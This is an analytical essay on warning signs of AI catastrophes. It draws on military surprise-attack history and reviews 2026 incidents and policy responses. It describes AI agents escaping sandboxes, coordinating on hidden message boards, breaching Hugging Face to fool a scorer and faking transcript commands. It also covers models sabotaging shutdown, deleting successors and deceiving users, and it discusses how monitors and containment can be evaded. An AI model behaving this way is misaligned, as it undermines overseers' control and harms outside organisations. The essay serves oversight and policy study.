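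Zamir's strategy also includes stopping severe threats as they develop. The army needs good intelligence to know which threats are growing. A strike on a build-up that would never have led to war is a very harmful false alarm. The army has not given up on warning. At the same conference, Zamir gave a certificate of appreciation to V., whose superiors had dismissed her warnings in 2023, and praised her "intellectual courage".

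### The limits of protection

Constant readiness wears out people and machines. In the 1950s many Americans believed that at any moment a third of the country's strategic bombers were in the air and ready to fight. Albert Wohlstetter calculated from evidence given to Congress that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, often without bombs or a full fuel load. Keeping a third of them aloft would have taken about eight times as much flying, and more armed bombers in the air would have made accidents more likely. An army can avoid some of this strain by choosing precautions that soldiers can repeat indefinitely, such as the dawn alert that Israel had neglected.

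Preparations can also provoke the attack they are meant to guard against. Dayan's worry about mobilising in 1973 was reasonable in general, because an enemy cannot easily tell whether a neighbour is calling up its reserves to defend itself or to attack. In Schelling's terms, mobilisation raises the enemy's estimate of the chance of being attacked. Mobilising did no harm in 1973, since Egypt and Syria had already decided to attack. A state that has a choice can prefer measures that are useless for attacking, such as shelters, minefields and well-stocked depots, to tanks near a border, which can be used for either purpose.

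An intelligent enemy will attack whatever remains unprotected. Albert Wohlstetter expected the Soviet Union to study all six hurdles and concentrate on the one where American forces were weakest. He also thought that spreading bombers over more bases would help only up to a point, because building and running another base costs far more than aiming one more missile at it. If the bases lay behind the radar line, dispersal also improved warning, because it forced the attacker to send a larger raid, which was easier to detect.

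Because attackers can change targets, protecting one site may just move the danger to another. Defences that are useful wherever the attack comes, such as a mobile reserve, spare communications, and commanders who have practised acting without orders, avoid this problem. But they do less for people at the first place attacked. Most of the Israelis who died on 7 October could no longer be saved by the time reinforcements arrived.

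Some harms are too great to absorb. General Glenn Kent studied how the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack with weapons, air and missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such measures by attacking with more weapons, and would spend less doing so than the United States spent on the measures. The government then put more emphasis on being able to retaliate. That policy protected the missiles rather than the population, and relied on Soviet leaders being unwilling to start a war they would not survive. The threat of retaliation does not protect against an accident, or against an attacker who does not care what happens to him.

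Finally, people who plan for resilience still need some idea of what is coming. Engelsberg Ideas' *Wise warnings matter even more in this age of pandemics* criticises the British government's 2021 review of security policy, which used the word "resilience" on 36 of its 111 pages and never mentioned "warning". The essay argues that a country cannot become resilient without any means of knowing that trouble is coming. That is true of measures a government can sustain only briefly, such as calling up reserves or closing a border, but less true of permanent ones. Israel did not need to know the date of the 1973 attack to fill its depots, because nobody doubted that a war with Egypt or Syria was possible.

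## Which signs could warn of a catastrophic AI incident?

Some researchers want to use military warning methods to watch for disasters caused by artificial intelligence, although no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. They have three kinds of incident in mind. The first is severe misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do great harm, for example by attacking a country's power grid. The second is a large accident, in which a system does great damage that nobody intended. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop, correct or contain what an AI system does.

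Writers disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI and that the consequences might be catastrophic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how severe the outcome is and how long it lasts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio distinguishes an active form, in which the system undermines human control, from a passive one, in which people stop supervising it. Tests of the AI might not reveal a passive loss, because it would show mainly in how people work, such as in the share of the AI's decisions that nobody checks.

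### Three sources of signs

Capability tests measure what an AI system could do, much as counting an enemy's tanks measures what its army could do. They are most useful for judging the risk of misuse, because a human attacker supplies the intention. OpenAI, for example, measures hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It switches off some safeguards during the test to find the most a model can do.

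Behaviour in tests or everyday use shows what a system tends to do, which may include things nobody asked for, such as lying to a user or disabling a program meant to stop it.

Near misses are incidents that did little harm but could have done more. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes one at OpenAI. A model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its closed test environment so that it could post them on a public website. People may wrongly conclude from the lack of harm in a near miss that their safeguards work.

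### Seven indicators and five levels

The Institute's main contribution is a list of indicators for loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted the list from "indications and warning", the method American intelligence developed during the Cold War. In their terms, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour.

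| Indicator | What the system does | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to follow instructions | In experiments, models that expected developers to replace them sometimes deleted their successors |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control | Models trained on user feedback learned to target the few users who were easy to manipulate |
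| Deception | Creates false beliefs in people | In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database, invented more than 4,000 user records and falsely said that nobody could undo the damage |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data, money or help beyond what people have allowed | None listed under this heading |
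| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend | An agent trained on game levels with a coin at the right-hand end kept running right when the coin was elsewhere |
| Drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour through updates and use | A 2023 study reported changes in ChatGPT's behaviour over time |

The five warning levels start from a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main criteria |
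|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more indicators in one system, or indications that become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
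| 5 | Control measures no longer work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

A behaviour that researchers have seen only in the laboratory therefore belongs at Level 1. It moves to Level 2 when it appears in real use, and to Level 3 when it recurs elsewhere or combines with another indicator. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

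Tkeshelashvili and colleagues built this scheme from four closed discussions with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two simulated crises. Experiments support part of it by showing that models can deceive, scheme and resist shutdown. Nobody can yet show that these behaviours predict loss of control, because there is no case of it to study. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also do not report testing whether two people assessing the same incident would choose the same level.

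Some indicators may be too common to be useful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure software written by AI models as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure software too, so this sign may be no more informative than the KGB's lit windows.

They also write that all seven indicators had already appeared, but they place none of their eleven groups of cases under unauthorised resource acquisition. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, writes more cautiously that some of the seven had appeared. Five months later, unauthorised resource acquisition was the clearest sign in a series of real incidents. This counts in the list's favour, because the Institute chose this indicator before having a good example of it.

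### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. These agents were taking the ExploitGym test, and OpenAI meant them to have no internet access, but they had got online on 8 July.

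In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said its staff had noticed agents in training leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. The agents had begun doing this by mid-May, and came to use the store as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a board a month later |
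| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
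| 19–20 July | After a further alert, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved | It stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week after it ended. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first and gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

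Collection worked fairly well in this case. The monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and staff found the right agents. But the alert seemed harmless, probably because ExploitGym is a hacking test and staff expected to see hacking, much as Israeli analysts expected troops at the Suez Canal during an exercise. The agents were taking the test, but that didn't rule out danger.

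Communication also failed. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it in June. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance.

The finding of 5 July was a clear warning sign, because agents had already taken control of one of the company's systems. OpenAI repaired the software, but the repairs did not change what the agents tended to do, so the day after the tests resumed, they found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

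OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight bias is less of a worry here than in many inquiries, because staff had investigated the alerts before the break-in. But judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI found other signs only when it searched its old records. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment outside their task. The automatic scoring had sometimes rewarded them for this, which can reinforce the behavior.

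Impossible tasks in a test may be another useful warning sign, and a developer can look for them before the test begins. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this test, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

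### What the investigators added

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. It also reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. The account of what staff noticed in May and June is therefore largely OpenAI's own. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, which it says could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

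OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, says they already had a way to get the answer to any task. They believed the automatic scorer would reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, most to learn more about the scorer so they could fool it. If Cotra is right, the incident is a warning about falsified records as well as cheating.

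Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, its rival Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs of its own that Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unreported for about three months.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case. An agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

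### Which level did these incidents reach?

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, because they had affected real systems and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. Its own criteria support higher ratings, since it found two indicators together in the Hugging Face case, a criterion for Level 3, and three in the British case, a criterion for Level 4. Reports later in August also described cooperation between agents and attempts to falsify records.

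If reversibility is the test, however, the incidents stayed below Level 4, because OpenAI could still shut its models down and did. A test with safeguards switched off also may not count as real use. The coding assistant that deleted a database in 2025 is similarly hard to classify. It showed three indicators, concealment and harm, but people contained the incident quickly.

These ambiguities matter if a government ties particular actions to each level, because officials would have to agree on the level before acting. American officers had the same trouble defining "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. The level also depends on how hard people look for incidents. Anthropic's review added three incidents to the record, but the danger had existed since April.

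### Ten thousand false alarms

An AI company cannot read all its agents' work, so it needs software to pick out the runs that people should check. Suppose its agents carry out 10 million runs, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will catch about 10 harmful runs and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in 1,000 will be right, even though the monitor's d′ of about 5.4 is far better than that of the medical tests and tornado forecasts compared earlier.

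False alarms are less disruptive here than in war. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alert, 10,000 alerts take 2,500 hours, a little more than one person works in a year. A large company can staff that, but no country could call up its reserves 10,000 times. False alarms become more disruptive if each alert stops work. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can rule out danger within 30 minutes.

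If people checked only the runs that two equally accurate, independent monitors both flagged, false alarms would fall from 10,000 to about 10, and roughly half the alerts would be correct. But a legitimate hacking test could set off both monitors, and an agent that falsified its records could hide from both.

Harmful runs may also come in groups, which makes them easier to find. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that caught only a tenth of them would have raised about 70 alerts, compared with about one for 1,200 harmless runs. A company that checks each alert separately could miss such a cluster of alerts.

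OpenAI says its new monitor, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert, on 27 June, reached the right people, but they let the test continue.

### How far does the comparison with surprise attack hold?

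Developers have an advantage over an intelligence service because they can inspect their own systems and run the same situation again under different conditions. Israeli analysts had no way to do this with Sadat in the autumn of 1973. After the break-in, OpenAI created a test of how readily models attack systems outside their task. In early results, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products.

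The models had also written out their plans to deceive the scorer, which gave investigators direct evidence of intent. But agents can tamper with such evidence. Cotra reports that about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but the faked commands could also mislead people who read the transcripts.

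Whaley could compare dozens of surprise attacks, but no catastrophic AI incident has happened, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for the warning signs. Near misses can substitute for catastrophes as evidence only if they have the same causes a catastrophe would have.

Experience with AI models also goes out of date quickly, because their capabilities change within months. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same weakness in the test environment and given up. Their failure did not show what a more capable model would do, though it might have made the environment seem secure. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

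Unlike attacks, accidents have no planner. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that technology can cause strategic surprises without anyone intending them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody chose the date of the break-in to catch Hugging Face off guard, or staged false alarms beforehand. For accidents of this kind, the safety records of aviation and nuclear power may be better guides than Pearl Harbor.

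The comparison with surprise attacks is much closer for misuse, because a human attacker can study the monitors and change his behaviour. OpenAI expects hostile groups to use teams of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The comparison would also be close for an AI system that deliberately hid its aims, because it could wait for a better moment, as Axelrod's attacker does.

### Will clear warnings come first?

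In AI risk research, a "warning shot" is an incident that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe. Some early writers on AI safety expected no warning shots, because a system that intended to seize power would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Others reply that models are very good at some things and poor at others, and that developers replace them often. A system might therefore overestimate its abilities, or act before it is replaced, and fail in public.

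Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. The attack is good evidence that serious misbehaviour can be discovered before a catastrophe. But these agents put little effort into hiding from people, so it is weaker evidence that a system that did hide would also be discovered.

Cotra thinks the attack may be the last clear warning. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. This impression rests largely on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running on an AI company's own computers, though she does not predict a takeover by then. The hidden group could bring in newer models, weaken the company's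 monitoring and gain influence as people handed over more work.

She adds that future agents might cover their tracks better and that companies might play down what they find. Tkeshelashvili sees a different danger, which is that people could lose control so gradually that they never notice. In that case there might be plenty of signs but no incident dramatic enough to count as a warning shot.

Opinions also differ on whether people would heed a clear warning. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do. It also complains that commentary on the 2026 incidents has been either very alarmist or too dismissive.

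Both sides can cite the response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, but the tests continued with only a short interruption. After the attack became public, OpenAI stopped all work on the model mainly responsible, a congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Publicity may explain the stronger reaction, but so may the harm, since by then the agents had broken into another company.

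## Should protection against AI catastrophes depend on warning?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but took them for ordinary test activity. Developers and governments can try to notice and act on such signs sooner. They can also keep safeguards running all the time, so that they work even if nobody notices anything. Companies and governments adopted or proposed measures of both kinds in the second half of 2026.

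### One threshold, from test to release

Many AI developers have policies that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous skill at which they promise to add safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies also commit developers to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

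For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

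The next three weeks of testing confirmed the suspicion. Astra had a perfect score on a test of attacks on known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on it and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another trial, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and announced its release two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first alarm.

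In some ways this is how a warning system should work. OpenAI acted on ambiguous evidence, as Copple wants armies to do, and its first steps were easy to reverse. But the company also set the threshold, ran the tests, judged whether its safeguards were good enough and profited from the release. One of those safeguards was training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get round this training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got through, and OpenAI relies on other safeguards to stop these.

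A more basic limit of the threshold is that it measures a model's skill and not its behaviour. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It later gave models the hardest tasks from the test those agents had been taking, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates only High, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards. Astra, the newer model, never tried. OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its authorised limits and designed this test itself, so the result may make Astra look safer than it is. Even so, a rating based on skill alone would have ranked Astra as the riskier model.

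Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework by 18 August. A safety threshold is a weak commitment if the company that set it can change it during an alarm, although this change was meant to cover dangers that the old version had missed.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI paused work twice. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let projects resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

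The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

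In both cases the pause prevented a repetition, not the incident itself. In the September case, the chain of warning broke at the decision, which took more than two hours. Collection, analysis and communication took less than 20 minutes.

| Measure | Who decides | Speed in 2026 | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI's leadership | Some work paused within a day of the finding | A delayed release |
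| Pause after the July break-in | OpenAI's leadership | Tests stopped about a week after the break-in ended | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run |
| Stopping the September training run | OpenAI's staff | About two and a half hours | One interrupted run |
| Pause after the September incident | OpenAI's leadership | Began after the run had stopped | 11 days of training and evaluation |
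| Government power to block a model, proposed in November | A public authority | Untested | A delay that the company could not end by itself |

In every case so far, the company has made the decision. The company bears the cost of a false alarm, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Under the threshold rule, a company that bore the whole cost of a pause but only a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe would demand evidence ten times as strong as the public would want.

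Competition also discourages pausing, because a company that pauses alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Anthropic's revised safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under it, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Close races are most likely when progress is fast, which is also when a pause might be most useful.

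Yet in November, without any incident forcing it to, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from that month to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. A company that drops a pledge may therefore still pause, but outsiders cannot count on it. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, under shared rules so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones.

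Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws that let authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He would also keep companies liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the safety rules. Liability would make a company pay for more of the damage when it misses a danger, but it works poorly for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

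### Would better warning have helped?

Several reforms are meant to get information about dangerous AI behaviour to people who can act on it. The July break-in is a rough test of each.

Incident-reporting laws come closest to existing practice. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice allows five days for a serious security breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties in California and the EU.

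None of these deadlines would have changed much if they had run from 19 or 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved, because it made its role public by 21 July. If they had run from 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July and a five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the break-in began on 11 July. California's 15-day deadline would have expired a week after the break-in ended.

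But the finding of 5 July was probably not reportable. California's definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. A law that required developers to report near misses inside their own systems would give officials better warning, though they would have to sort through many more reports. It would also need to require developers to look for near misses, since Anthropic could not have reported its April incident at the time because nobody there had noticed it.

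Federal review of models before release would not have helped either, because the agents were running unreleased models in an internal test. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (Easterly, 2026) describes an executive order that set up such a review in early summer. Officials finished a framework for it by the 1 August deadline but had not published its wording, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Lieu). Amodei's proposal would cover this gap by requiring a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a model or using one internally.

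Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, might have made more difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having them and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. The evaluators would check that staff followed safety rules, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun similar work there.

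An evaluator at OpenAI in June could have put together what separate teams had seen, and she would have had less reason than the staff to let the tests continue. But she might have accepted the same innocent explanation. OpenAI and its evaluators agree on the scope of the work, and the company's protocols cover disputes and when evaluators may publish. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may be slow to raise an alarm that could turn out to be false.

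In September the United States and China set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls an incident reporting hotline. It would not have helped in July, because no Chinese system was involved. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, a call from Washington might have kept Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. However, a government cannot pass on what the company doesn't know, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents. A reassurance sent over the hotline could also be false, so the government receiving it would have to decide how far to trust it.

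Jen Easterly, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a weekly federal AI risks council in an August commentary, published in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment, with the evidence for and against each scenario, for one White House official with authority to order more tests or call an emergency response. Easterly thinks the government could do this without a new law or agency.

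Easterly's design addresses scattered reports and leaders who hear a warning but do nothing, two problems that recur in the history of surprise attacks. The council could have met about six times between the first sighting of the message board in late May and the break-in. But OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know about the message board, so its representative would have had nothing to tell the council. After July the council could have compared the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic with the British one and asked whether they had a common cause.

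A council that looks every week for the most dangerous plausible explanation will always find one, and officials may stop listening, as Elazar's colleagues did after May 1973. The evidence against each scenario would help only if the members took it as seriously as the evidence for it. Recording how likely each scenario seemed would also let someone score the council's judgement later.

### Safeguards that need no sign

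The simplest standing safeguard is isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes environments meant to contain models during research, and OpenAI no longer connects the environments in which it trains its most advanced models to the live internet. It has also designed its networks so that breaking into one system does not by itself give access to the others. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on separate groups of computers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

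Isolation would have stopped the July agents if it had held. But in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its barriers, a model got through another gap, and only the monitoring system detected it. A company that gives up monitoring because its barriers are strong is relying on them to hold, as Israel did at the Gaza border.

Another approach is to require developers to demonstrate safety before they proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should document the safety of every advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as is done in other industries where accidents can kill. Unlike a threshold, which lets a developer continue until someone finds danger, a safety case must show that the danger is small before the developer may continue. OpenAI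 admits that it cannot yet make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

Waiting periods are cruder but easier to check. Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to make the next generation more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds a better successor without people involved. The wait applies even if the model looks harmless, so researchers have time to find dangers they missed at first.

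Staged release limits how many people can use a new ability at first. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills, and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. If defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, the delay protects even people who have never heard of the tool. The benefit lasts only until a rival or a thief makes a similar model available.

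A tested way to shut systems down is partly a standing safeguard. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which gives each research job an identity number. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks whether that job still has permission. After someone cancels the permission, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. The shutdown does not depend on the job obeying an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, the models in OpenAI's most advanced research stop too, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

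Someone or something must still decide to stop the job. In September, staff lost time partly because they were unsure whether to act, and a faster switch would not resolve that uncertainty. OpenAI's monitor can now order the stop itself, which removes the hesitation but makes a false alarm more disruptive. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published how many false alerts have stopped work, or any independent test of the system. The system also works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it could not stop a stolen copy of a model.

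Protecting likely targets helps against any attacker, human or AI. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months, and calls for the federal government to help decide which flaws to fix first. A power company can keep manual controls, and a hospital can practise working for a week without its computers. Laboratories that make DNA to order can check each customer and sequence, which makes it harder to build a dangerous virus with or without AI help. These measures would also protect against ordinary criminals, so they can be worth having even if no AI catastrophe happens.

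### Paying now or betting on detection

The argument for waiting for a sign is that precautions use resources and hinder work every day, while the danger may never come. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors. Its safeguards on Astra also sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. The two pauses of 2026 lasted 25 days in total, so even if they had halted everything, they would have taken about 7 per cent of the year. A permanent safeguard that slowed all research by a tenth would have delayed the company more.

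Precautions taken too early may also be the wrong ones. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive anyone or carry out an attack, and researchers would have had little to study. He now considers the extra time from slowing down valuable, because today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. On this view, developers can learn from signs of danger both what to prepare for and when to prepare.

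The opposing argument is that a threshold protects people only if the test brings out the model's full ability, someone thought to test for that kind of danger, and the developer acts before the harm. The second condition was not met in the July incident, because OpenAI's framework had no threshold for what 700 cooperating agents might decide to do. Speed makes the third harder to meet. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

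The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the incidents outsiders know about may be only "the tip of the iceberg". If so, the case for standing safeguards is stronger, because policymakers who wait for warning signs will see only a small share of them.

Isolation, practised shutdown and stronger hospitals and power grids should not wait for a warning, because they are cheap compared with the harm they could limit and useful against many dangers. Stopping a company's most important training for months is expensive, so it makes more sense to do that in response to evidence. A failure to show that the model is safe could count as evidence, so that the decision need not wait for an incident. Monitoring should also be permanent, even though its purpose is to give warning, because by the time a developer learns that it needed monitoring, it is too late to start.

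### Harms that nobody can undo

Recovery was possible after the July break-in. A company can rebuild its systems and a country can restore its electricity, although people may die during the outage. Even the takeover that Amodei describes might be reversible if engineers could clean the infected computers and cut off the models behind it.

Some harms do not allow this. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer cannot get them back or shut down the copies. A new disease that spreads easily may kill millions before a vaccine exists. In the most severe form of loss of control, recovery is impossible by definition. An official who waited for the highest warning level that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose could no longer do anything useful.

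Resilience helps little with such harms, and a warning helps only if it comes while people can still prevent them. Easterly writes that the last chance to prevent them will come before the evidence is complete. A threshold for these harms therefore has to be well below the level at which a model could cause them. The developer must also judge a more capable model partly from tests of a weaker one, and nobody knows how reliable that is.

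People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Amodei rejects a general halt because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also thinks careful work can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. He calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

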